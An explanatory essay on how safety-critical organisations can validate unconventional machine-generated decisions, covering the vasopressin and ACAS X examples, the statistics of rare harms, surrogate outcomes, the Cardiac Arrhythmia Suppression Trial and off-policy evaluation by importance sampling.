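# Validating unconventional automated decisions before safety-critical organisations adopt them

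## What makes an automated recommendation unconventional and hard to check

Hospitals, airlines and infrastructure operators receive computer-generated advice based on past data or mathematical models, and some of it contradicts what their trained staff would do. Validating such advice means finding out, before anyone follows it, whether it would do more good than harm.

In septic shock, an infection makes the patient's blood pressure collapse. Doctors treat it with norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels, and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) derived a rule for when to add vasopressin. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program searches for the decisions that earn the highest score over time. When they applied the rule to the records of 10,217 patients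 from 227 US hospitals, it recommended vasopressin for 87% of them, whereas their doctors had given it to 31%.

Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Experts wrote its logic by hand as a large set of rules. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes a different approach for its successor, ACAS X. Engineers assign a large penalty to a near-collision and a small one to each alert, and a computer works backwards from the moment of possible collision to find the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. In a simplified version of the model, when the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the best action is sometimes to delay the alert, because waiting may reveal which aircraft will end up higher. This surprised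 many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

### The terms

A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The vasopressin rule and the ACAS X table are both policies. *Established practice* is what competent staff now do in a given situation, which may be unwritten or differ from the written procedure. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, gives the figures for vasopressin. Guidelines recommend adding it when the norepinephrine dose reaches about 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors in the vasopressin study typically added it at 0.37, while the learned rule typically recommended adding it at 0.20.

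An *unconventional recommendation* is a machine recommendation that staff following established practice would seldom or never carry out. "Seldom" has no agreed cut-off. The natural measure is how often staff took the recommended action in comparable past situations, which depends on which staff are counted. In the data of Kalimouttou and colleagues, doctors at a group of Pennsylvania hospitals typically added vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.6, and doctors at five Californian hospitals at 0.14. Starting vasopressin at 0.20 would therefore be very early at the Pennsylvania hospitals but slightly late at the Californian ones.

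A *safety-critical organisation* is one whose ordinary decisions can kill or seriously injure people. Before such an organisation tries an unconventional idea, even for a month, it needs a good reason to think the trial will be safe.

### One patient, two treatments

A doctor treating a patient in septic shock who is already on norepinephrine can add vasopressin now or hold off. If the doctor holds off and the patient dies two days later, no record or later inquiry can establish whether the patient would have lived had the doctor added the drug. *ABC'S of AI* (Murray, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) defines the outcome that a different decision would have produced as the *counterfactual*.

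The patient's outcome is Y₁ with the drug and Y₀ without it. The drug's effect on this patient is Y₁ − Y₀, but we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

The usual solution is to compare groups. If a thousand similar patients received the drug and a thousand did not, the difference between their death rates estimates the drug's average effect, provided that the factors that led doctors to choose it did not otherwise affect survival. This condition often fails. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) gives the example of a drug that doctors prescribe only for mild cases. The patients who take it will do better than the rest even if it is useless. This is *confounding*, the distortion that arises when something influences both the action and the outcome. Confounding probably makes vasopressin look worse than it is, since doctors tend to add it when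 norepinephrine alone is failing.

### Why an accurate prediction does not validate an action

A prediction is a claim about what will happen, whereas the value of a recommendation depends on how the outcome of following it compares with the outcome of not following it, and only one of those can be observed. The two are easy to confuse because organisations often base recommendations on predictions. For example, a model predicts each patient's chance of survival, and the hospital treats those above some threshold. Researchers then check whether the predictions were accurate and mistake this for a test of the treatment rule.

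van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how badly this can go. In their hypothetical case, a cancer centre wants to spare dying patients the side effects of needless radiotherapy. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and it reserves treatment for the patients whom the model expects to live longest, which means those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. The centre now treats the patients who gain nothing and turns away those who would have gained.

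In a hypothetical example, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours, 100 have fast-growing ones, and all receive radiotherapy. Sixty of the slow group and 40 of the fast group live six months. Radiotherapy doesn't affect survival in the slow group, but only 20 of the fast group would live that long without it. The new policy withholds it from the fast group, so the total number of survivors falls from 100 to 80.

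The model now looks better. A standard measure of predictive skill is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half. In this example it rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The centre denied the fast group a treatment that worked, and their deaths matched the forecast, so a team that monitors only accuracy would report a success.

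van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a deliberately simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient feature and a past policy that treated either everyone or no one. The general point does not need that setting. Accuracy on past data measures how well a model describes outcomes under the old policy, and the question is what happens under a new one. They also prove, perhaps unexpectedly, that if a model's stated probabilities match the observed frequencies both before and after a hospital starts acting on it, then acting on it changed nothing.

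### How far a recommendation departs from practice

If checking a recommendation always means judging an unseen outcome, it matters how close past staff came to producing that outcome. Recommendations depart from practice in roughly three ways: they propose a familiar action at a different time or dose, a familiar action for different cases, or an action nobody has taken.

A change of time or dose is the easiest to study. Kalimouttou and colleagues found 2,362 patients to whom the rule and the doctors would both have given vasopressin at some point, and in 338 of them (14%) the doctor started it in the hour the rule chose. Agreement was low, but hospital records contain many starts a few hours earlier or later, and results at one time or dose are evidence about neighbouring ones. A drug that helps at one dose of norepinephrine probably does not turn harmful at a slightly lower one. Hospitals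 can also test such a change directly without asking staff to do anything very unusual. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that compares two thresholds for adding the drug, the lower a quarter of the higher. Larger changes are harder to study. Past records would contain almost no evidence about a tenfold overdose, even though it is nominally a familiar drug at a different dose.

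Extending a familiar action to different cases is harder to check. The same rule would have started vasopressin in 8,884 patients, while doctors started it in 3,186, so at least 5,698 of the patients the rule selects never received the drug. ACAS X also partly fits this category. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that ACAS X uses the same set of alerts as TCAS, so pilots hear familiar instructions, but at different times and in different encounters.

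Few records show a familiar action being used in unfamiliar cases, and those that exist are likely to be unrepresentative. A doctor who gave vasopressin to a patient who seemed only mildly ill presumably had a reason, which may not be in the file. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the data offer least support. This is partly because an action tried only a few times can look excellent by chance, and a program that searches for the highest score will select such actions.

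No records exist for an action that nobody has taken. TCAS instructs pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate, but never to turn. If a successor issued turn instructions, no archive of TCAS alerts, however long, would show how crews respond to them. Engineers could still reason from physics, build a simulator or ask experienced pilots, but each of these replaces observation with some kind of model, so the conclusion depends on that model's assumptions.

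Suppose a hospital has 10,000 relevant patient records, and about 40% of such patients die. If staff took the recommended action in 14% of the records, the hospital can use those 1,400 patients to estimate the death rate under that action to within about 3 percentage points. If staff took it in one record out of 200, there are only 50 patients and the margin is about 14 points, too wide to tell whether the action raises or lowers the death rate. If staff never took it, the hospital can't estimate the death rate from these records at all. These margins understate the uncertainty, especially for the rarer action, because they account for chance but not confounding, which is likely to be worse when staff act against their own habits.

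Real policies combine these departures, and small ones add up. The vasopressin rule makes a new decision every hour, so by the second day a patient treated under it may be in a condition that doctors following their usual practice would seldom have produced. Zhao suggests using the distance between a new policy and past practice to indicate how much of the proposal remains untested. That seems right, though the distance doesn't measure danger, since a policy can be far from past practice and still be excellent.

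### Two ways to be wrong

An organisation can adopt a harmful procedure, or it can reject a beneficial one. Both errors cost lives, but they look very different afterwards.

If 400 of a hospital's 1,000 patients die under established practice, and the hospital rejects a new policy that would have reduced the deaths to 380, nobody can tell which 20 patients would have lived. The number of deaths is about the same as the year before, each death certificate lists an ordinary cause, and staff followed the procedure. Families have no grounds to ask about a policy they never heard of.

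Now suppose the hospital adopts a policy that raises the deaths to 420. The extra twenty deaths are just as hard to pick out statistically. But investigators can start from the fact that someone approved the change on a known date, and that in each case staff visibly departed from what their colleagues elsewhere would have done. So the second error is invisible partly because of statistics, and probably more because of how people assign blame.

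Aviation offers a partial parallel. Analysts of collision-avoidance systems sort near-collisions in simulation into induced ones, which happen only because of the system's advice, and unresolved ones, which happen with or without it. Holland and colleagues report that induced ones typically receive more attention, even though the aircraft come equally close in both. A near-collision that a system fails to prevent is not quite the same as a benefit that an organisation declines, but in both cases the harm a system causes gets more attention.

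Rejecting automated advice sometimes causes harm that is easy to see. Over Überlingen in Germany in 2002, one crew received a TCAS advisory to climb but descended on an air traffic controller's instruction, and their aircraft hit another whose pilot was following TCAS. The error was visible because it concerned one piece of advice at one moment, and the collision followed directly. When an organisation declines a whole policy, there is usually no single event that shows the mistake.

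Monitoring the wrong number can lead an organisation to keep a harmful policy or drop a beneficial one. The radiotherapy model was a harmful policy that looked good, and van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that the reverse also happens. Suppose a model flags 100 people at high risk of a heart attack and 100 at low risk, and 30 of the first group and 10 of the second go on to have one. Doctors then start giving the high-risk group a drug that works, and their heart attacks fall to 12. Because the two groups now have similar numbers of heart attacks, the model's score on the measure used above drops from 0.66 to 0.53, barely better than chance. A hospital that retires models when their accuracy falls would withdraw this one and end a policy that was preventing 18 heart attacks.

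### Move 37

The best-known unconventional machine decision is a move in the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played it in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. The move, the 37th of the second game, was so strange that commentators at first suspected that the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake (Kahn, 2019, *Learning to love the bot*). AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play there. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

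AlphaGo's move 37 was a familiar action in an unfamiliar case, because every player places stones but hardly any would have placed one there. It was easier and safer to test than a medical recommendation. The rules of Go define winning, the game finished the same day, and a blunder would have lost AlphaGo one game. Anyone can also set up the position again and play it out with a different move, which comes close to showing what would have happened otherwise.

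Even so, the win is weaker evidence for the move than its fame suggests, because AlphaGo won four of the five games in the match and might well have won this one with a conventional reply. The match tested the whole policy, and move 37 was one decision within it. Rarity is not evidence that a move is good either. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same one-in-10,000 odds for a move that Lee played in the fourth game, which helped him beat the program. People remember both moves because they worked, but equally rare moves that lose the game are presumably far more common.

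Writing for company directors, Kahn asked how a board is supposed to tell AlphaGo's move 37 from the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in which pilots did not fully understand an automated system that was acting on faulty sensor data. A Go commentator who was unsure about move 37 could wait for the end of the game, but a hospital considering the vasopressin rule has no equivalent test. Between 28% and 43% of the patients in the study's outside datasets died in hospital under ordinary care, so a single death or recovery under the new rule would not show whether the rule was right.

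## What rare and slow outcomes allow a test to show

The most direct way to check a new policy is to follow it for a while and count the harm. The count may reveal little if the harm is rare, like a mid-air collision, or slow to appear, like the return of a cancer. Watching more cases helps with rare harm, but a five-year outcome still takes five years to observe, however many hospitals take part.

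### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy causes serious harm with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent of each other. The probability of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of p under which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This result is called the *rule of three*. If no events occur in n trials, the 95% upper bound on their probability is about 3/n.

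A hospital that uses a new procedure on 300 patients without a serious complication can claim, with 95% confidence, that the complication rate is below 1 in 100. That limit may be too high to be useful. If the old procedure caused serious complications in 1 patient in 1,000, the new one could cause them nearly ten times as often and still be consistent with this result.

Mid-air collisions are much harder to test for. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate for jet transport at about one collision per 650 million flight hours, and world traffic at more than 75 million hours a year. To show from a clean record alone that a replacement for TCAS does not raise the collision rate, the test would need 3 × 650 million = 1.95 billion flight hours. Every jet airliner in the world would have to fly with the new system for about 26 years without a collision.

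A system exactly as safe as today's would probably fail this test, because it would have three collisions on average in 1.95 billion hours and only about a 5% chance (e⁻³) of having none. A system ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one collision would make the test easier to pass, but establishing the same bound would then take about 3.1 billion hours, or 41 years.

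The calculation also assumes that p stays the same. Katz and colleagues point out that the design of TCAS relies on assumptions that suited the 1990s, and that traffic density and aircraft performance have both changed since. A 26-year test would partly measure conditions that no longer existed when it ended.

### Detecting a difference between two rare harms

Most organisations want to know something slightly different, which is whether a new policy causes less harm than the old one. Suppose the old policy harms a proportion p₁ of cases and the new one p₂, and a trial assigns cases to the two at random. The number of cases needed in each arm of the trial is approximately

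n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%, counting errors in both directions. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% *power*, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

For a policy that would cut serious harm from 2.0 to 1.5 per 1,000 cases, the sample-size formula gives 7.85 × 0.00349 / 0.00000025, or about 110,000 cases in each arm. A hospital with 10,000 such cases a year would need 22 years to reach the total of 220,000 alone.

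For a policy that cuts deaths by the same proportion, but from 40% to 30%, the formula gives about 350 patients per arm. The numbers differ because a trial's information comes mostly from the cases in which something goes wrong. The large trial would record about 385 harms among its 220,000 cases, and the small one about 250 deaths among 700 patients. Halving the baseline rate roughly doubles the cases needed for a given proportional improvement, and halving the improvement roughly quadruples them.

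Organisations can be falsely reassured when a trial that is too small finds no significant difference. With 5,000 cases per arm and a baseline harm rate of 2 per 1,000, a trial would miss a doubling of harm more than half the time. Non-inferiority trials require the organisation to state beforehand how much extra harm it needs to rule out, but they don't make rare events more frequent.

### Why testing alone cannot reach ultra-high reliability

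Engineers who build flight-control software face far stricter targets than a hospital does. A typical requirement is a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate this. A system that just meets the requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years on average to see one copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. A single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

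Extrapolating from early test results can still require impractically long testing. In this method, programmers fix each bug as it appears, and a curve fitted to the falling failure rate is used to predict later rates. Butler and Finelli applied it to data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure rate had dropped steeply over its first six bug fixes. On the fitted curve, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

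Another shortcut is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together in only about three runs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, presumably because the programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, if a doctor checks a machine's advice and both tend to misjudge the same patients, the check catches fewer errors than their separate error rates suggest.

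Software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini also argued in 1993 that testing could not establish such figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* adds that IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, acknowledges how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability statistically. For example, someone who initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, and then sees a system run for t hours without failing, should put the chance of another t hours without failure at only one half.

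Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for programs that run much faster in testing than in service. A program that receives one input a day in service, but that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard. The vasopressin rule makes hourly decisions, so it too would run far faster on a computer than at the bedside. But testers must also determine whether each answer is correct. They can compare flight-control software's output with a specification, whereas the correct answer for the vasopressin rule depends on what would have happened to the patient under a different decision. Fast testing can therefore show that the program computes the rule correctly, but not whether the rule is good for patients.

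These arguments concern targets for extremely rare harms. A harm that occurs in 2 of every 1,000 cases is common by comparison, and a large enough group of hospitals could measure it. The main obstacles are cost and time.

### Adding what engineers already know

Before a test begins, engineers have usually verified parts of the design, run simulations and seen how similar systems performed. Bayesian inference can take this knowledge into account. The assessor expresses it as a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates the prior as test results arrive. But a test with no failures provides little information, so the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate.

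In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs that evidence can support, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to deaths caused by self-driving cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε, along with a tiny lower bound on any car's death rate.

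Suppose the assessor wants to show that the rate is below some bound b, which is less strict than the goal. If the test produces no deaths, the least favourable prior puts all of the θ at exactly ε, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above b, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. After n miles without a death, the odds that the rate is below b are then at least

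[θ / (1 − θ)] × exp((b − ε) × n)

where exp(x) means e to the power x.

American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Zhao and colleagues set b to that figure and ε to a hundredth of it, and asked for 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. The classical method, the rule of three, requires 275 million regardless of prior belief. The formula gives the same mileage as the classical method when θ is about one half.

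Prior evidence can reduce the test driving needed by three quarters, but only if there is already good reason to believe that the cars are a hundred times safer than people. The paper suggests basing θ on how often similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. That is reasonable for a simple emergency-braking unit. But few systems similar to a learned treatment policy that contradicts established practice have a long record, so a realistic θ might well be low, and conservative inference would then require more testing than the classical method. Conservative inference also cannot support a claim stricter than ε, however long the test runs.

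A single death also changes the result considerably. After one death, the 90% assessor needs 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of about 4 deaths per billion miles, while someone who starts from a flat prior needs 1.15 billion. The assessor needs more because "at least a hundred times safer than people" includes cars so safe that they would kill once in a million billion miles, and such a car would almost certainly not have killed anyone yet. In the worst case, the death therefore counts very heavily against the belief that the car is safe.

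The method assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the miles are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what happens to conservative claims when independence may fail, as it surely does when a policy makes 48 hourly decisions about one patient. Software updates are a separate problem. If a company retrains the software after a car has driven its 69 million miles, Zhao and colleagues calculate that an assessor who is 99% confident that the new version is no worse needs about 19 million further miles. An assessor who is 80% confident needs 170 million, far more than the original version needed, because the strong belief that the software met its engineering goal applied to the old version.

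Extra evidence about the old version cannot fully make up for doubt about the new one. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle that moves to a new setting, with 90% confidence that it will be no less safe there. Given 200 clean scenarios in the new setting, adding 1,000 from the old one raises the assessor's confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. A similar limit should apply to hospitals that import a policy or retrain it every year.

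An alarm can fail by sounding needlessly or by staying silent when it should sound. If logs count failures without separating these two kinds, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, as Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*.

Aircraft certification suggests a way to work within these limits. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that flight tests before certification might cover about 1,000 flights, whereas the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. No regulator could have had evidence for that many flights in advance. The regulator needs enough confidence for perhaps the first six months of a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, they support the next six months of a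 larger fleet. A hospital group could likewise approve a policy for two wards on evidence that would not justify using it everywhere. This works only if failures show up promptly, because six months without failure provide very little evidence about a harm that takes five years to appear.

### Substitutes for a slow or rare outcome

When the outcome that matters is too slow or too rare to observe in a test, researchers usually measure something else. A *surrogate outcome* is an early or frequent measurement used in its place, such as tumour size instead of survival. A *near-miss indicator* counts events that could have led to harm but did not, such as two aircraft passing too close or a pharmacist catching a wrong dose.

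A surrogate must do more than correlate with the real outcome. Fever is correlated with death from infection, but a drug that lowers the fever may not treat the infection. The strict condition is that the action affects the real outcome only through the surrogate. Then, among patients with the same surrogate value, knowing who received the treatment would not help predict who will die. A drug that improves the surrogate but also damages the heart through an unrelated mechanism fails this condition.

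Researchers can check whether a surrogate predicts the real outcome only in trials that measured both, and the results carry over to another treatment only if it works in much the same way. Surrogates are therefore least dependable for the most unconventional recommendations, because nobody has run such trials on similar treatments.

Near-misses are a valid indicator of harm only if the new policy does not change the fraction of incidents, meaning near-misses and accidents combined, that end in harm. This is because the rate of harm equals the rate of incidents multiplied by that fraction. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 dosing errors a year, of which 1% reach the patient and cause injury. An automated system cuts the errors to 500, but staff come to trust it and check less carefully, so 3% now cause injury. Injuries therefore rise from 10 to 15 a year, even though there are fewer errors.

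Self-driving car companies, for example, report how often a human driver has to take over. Zhao and colleagues argue that extrapolating the trend in these takeovers is no basis for a safety claim. Takeovers might fall because the software has improved, but also because the roads are easier or the drivers more relaxed. Even a single event can be hard to classify. Salako and Muhammad note that a safe outcome after a car brakes does not show that it needed to brake, so an analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Collision-avoidance engineers avoid some of this difficulty by replaying simulated encounters with and without the system.

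Deaths during a study also weaken surrogates, because researchers cannot measure a surrogate in a patient who has died. *Surrogate endpoints and competing risk of death in cardiac arrest research* (McCredie and Scales, 2016) describes this as a significant problem in the field, where early studies typically rely on surrogates and most patients die before leaving hospital.

*Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 95 patients with suspected heart attacks to lorcainide, a drug against irregular heartbeats, or to a placebo. At six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients they could still measure had severe irregularities, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo, and the researchers concluded that the drug was effective. But by then 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 on placebo. If death also counts as a bad result, 11 of 33 patients did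 badly on the drug and 14 of 35 on placebo, a small difference.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known failure of a surrogate also involves heart rhythm. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra, premature heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the reasoning behind treatment, which was that a heart attack damages the heart's muscle and electrical system, causing extra beats that can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping. Drugs that suppress the extra beats should therefore save lives. Nobody knew whether they did, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested them.

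The trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres and was meant to randomise 4,400 patients, according to the registry record that the software company Veeva reproduces. It tested the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine. Patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier, as *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes, and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

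Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs openly and monitored their heart rhythm. By the end of March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and in 1,727 of them (75%) a drug had suppressed the extra beats, which were the surrogate outcome. Only these patients entered the main comparison, in which the investigators randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo without telling patients or doctors which.

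The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. Of the 730 patients on the drugs, 56 (7.7%) had died, compared with 22 of 725 (3.0%) on placebo, a risk ratio of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). Nonfatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular rhythm, which doctors had prescribed the drugs to prevent, totalled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped both drugs in April 1989. Journal Watch reports the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

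Deaths were common enough that, by the formula for comparing two proportions, a trial needed only about 360 patients per arm to detect the difference between 3.0% and 7.7%. But it needed a placebo group to reveal the harm. The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 22 patients, yet a doctor prescribing them in an ordinary clinic would have seen the extra beats disappear and 92% of the patients alive ten months later. The deaths would have looked like the sudden deaths that some heart attack survivors suffer anyway. Near-misses would probably not have revealed the danger either, since fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups.

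The investigators continued with moricizine and sought patients at higher risk of serious rhythm problems, who seemed more likely to benefit. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they stopped that drug too, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

Philosophers of medicine disagree about the general lesson. Howick uses the case to argue that statistical evidence is more trustworthy than reasoning from mechanisms. Holman replies that drug companies' financial interests had distorted the evidence, so the case can't settle which kind is better. On either reading, a plausible mechanism did not protect these patients. An organisation that accepts Howick's reading will give less weight to a plausible explanation of why a new policy recommended by a machine should work.

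The trial may also have led doctors into the opposite error, withholding drugs from patients they could help. The *Preliminary report* stated that nobody knew whether the trial's results applied to other patients. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that treatment guidelines nevertheless extended the warning to related drugs and other kinds of heart disease, without relevant data. Most of the trial's patients had had a recent heart attack, and only 19% had undergone a catheter procedure to reopen their arteries, so they were unlike many heart patients today. Later trials excluded people with these other kinds of heart disease, which left little chance of finding out whether flecainide would help some of them.

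## Estimating a new policy's results from past records

Most safety-critical organisations keep years of records of what their staff did and what happened next. *Counterfactual evaluation* uses these records to estimate what would have happened if staff had followed a different policy. It puts nobody at risk and avoids waiting for slow outcomes, because a patient treated six years ago already has a five-year result. Machine-learning papers call it off-policy evaluation because it evaluates one policy using data from another.

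The records usually include some patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have recommended. Their outcomes are evidence about the policy, but these patients may differ from the rest, and there may be very few of them. Statisticians have several methods for handling these problems, and all the methods rely on the same three assumptions.

### Consistency, no unmeasured confounding, and overlap

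*Consistency* means that a patient recorded as receiving an action had the outcome that the action would produce under the new policy. Zhao warns that an "action" in a health record may be an order for treatment rather than its delivery. Suppose a drug cuts the death rate from 40% to 30%, but a fifth of the patients for whom doctors order it never receive it, for reasons unrelated to their health. The death rate among patients with an order is then 32%. A new policy with the same lapses would also have a rate of 32%, but an automated pump that delivers every dose would lower it to 30%.

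*No unmeasured confounding* means that, among patients with the same recorded situation, the choice of action did not depend on anything else that affects the outcome. Suppose half of a group of patients are frail and half are robust. Doctors can see this at the bedside but do not record it. With or without a certain drug, 60% of the frail patients and 20% of the robust ones die. Doctors give the drug to 10% of the frail patients and 30% of the robust ones. The death rate is then 30% among patients who received the drug and 42.5% among those who did not, so the drug appears to save lives. A larger database would reduce the random error in this comparison but would not remove the bias.

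*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) explains that no statistical test can show that the records contain every confounder. Someone who knows the work has to judge whether the records contain everything that staff acted on. Analysts can also lose recorded information, because they usually compress each patient's history into a short summary. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 groups and learned a treatment policy from the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

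*Overlap* means that, in every kind of situation, past staff sometimes took the action the new policy would take. If doctors never withheld a drug from the sickest fifth of patients, the records contain no evidence of how those patients would fare under a policy that does. Suppose 35% of the other patients would die under that policy. Their deaths contribute 28 percentage points to the overall death rate, and deaths among the sickest fifth could add anything from 0 to 20. The records therefore only narrow the overall rate to between 28% and 48%. An analyst can check for overlap by counting how often staff took the policy's action in each kind of situation.

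### Weighting the records

Suppose a new policy gives a drug to everyone, and the records cover 500 mildly ill and 500 severely ill patients. Doctors gave the drug to 400 of the mild patients, of whom 40 died, and to 100 of the severe patients, of whom 50 died. The death rate among treated patients is 90 out of 500, or 18%. As an estimate for the new policy, this is too low, because most of the treated patients were only mildly ill.

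*Importance sampling* corrects the mix of patients by weighting those who were treated. Doctors treated 80% of the mild patients, so each treated mild patient stands for 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. They treated 20% of the severe patients, so each of those stands for 5. The weighted deaths come to 40 × 1.25 + 50 × 5 = 300 out of 1,000, or 30%.

When a policy makes several decisions about the same patient, the weights multiply. For a record with T decisions, the weight is

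w = [new(a₁) / past(a₁)] × [new(a₂) / past(a₂)] × … × [new(a_T) / past(a_T)]

The actions a₁ to a_T are the ones that staff actually took. new(a) is the probability that the new policy would take that action in that situation, and past(a) is the probability that past staff would. The estimated result of the new policy is the average of weight times outcome over all N records:

V = (w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_N Y_N) / N

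Many learned policies recommend exactly one action in each situation, so new(a) is 1 if staff took that action and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement during a patient's stay then gives the whole record a weight of zero, as *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out.

If the three assumptions hold and the past probabilities are known, importance sampling is *unbiased*, meaning its errors would average to zero over many sets of records. Its weakness is *variance*, how much the estimate would change from one set of records to another. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, note that the variance easily grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

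Analysts usually have to estimate past(a) from the records, and small errors in these estimates also multiply across decisions. If the true probability is 12% at each of three decisions but the analyst estimates 10%, a matching record gets a weight of 1,000 instead of 579.

The weights also determine how much detail a database must keep. Suppose a hospital stores norepinephrine doses only as "below 0.25" or "0.25 and above", and a new policy adds vasopressin at 0.20. Patients at 0.10 and 0.22 have identical records, but the policy would give vasopressin only to the second. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that the records determine a policy's value only if all the histories that share a record have the same weight for each action. If the weights differ, adding more patients will not make the value recoverable. Records that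 determine neither of two policies' values can sometimes still be used to compare the policies, because the missing details may all affect both equally.

### Ten patients out of 10,000

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 records and a new policy that matches established practice except at three points in each patient's treatment. At each point, staff took the recommended action 10% of the time, regardless of what they had done earlier. The chance that a record matches the policy at all three points is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so about 10 records match. Each matching record has a weight of 1,000, and the rest have a weight of zero.

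The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information as the weighted ones. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) gives the usual formula:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here the effective sample size is (10 × 1,000)² / (10 × 1,000²) = 10. If the policy's true death rate is 40%, an estimate from ten patients has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size further. If nine of the patients had a weight of 1,000 and the tenth a weight of 9,000, it would be 3.6, and one patient's outcome would determine half of the estimate.

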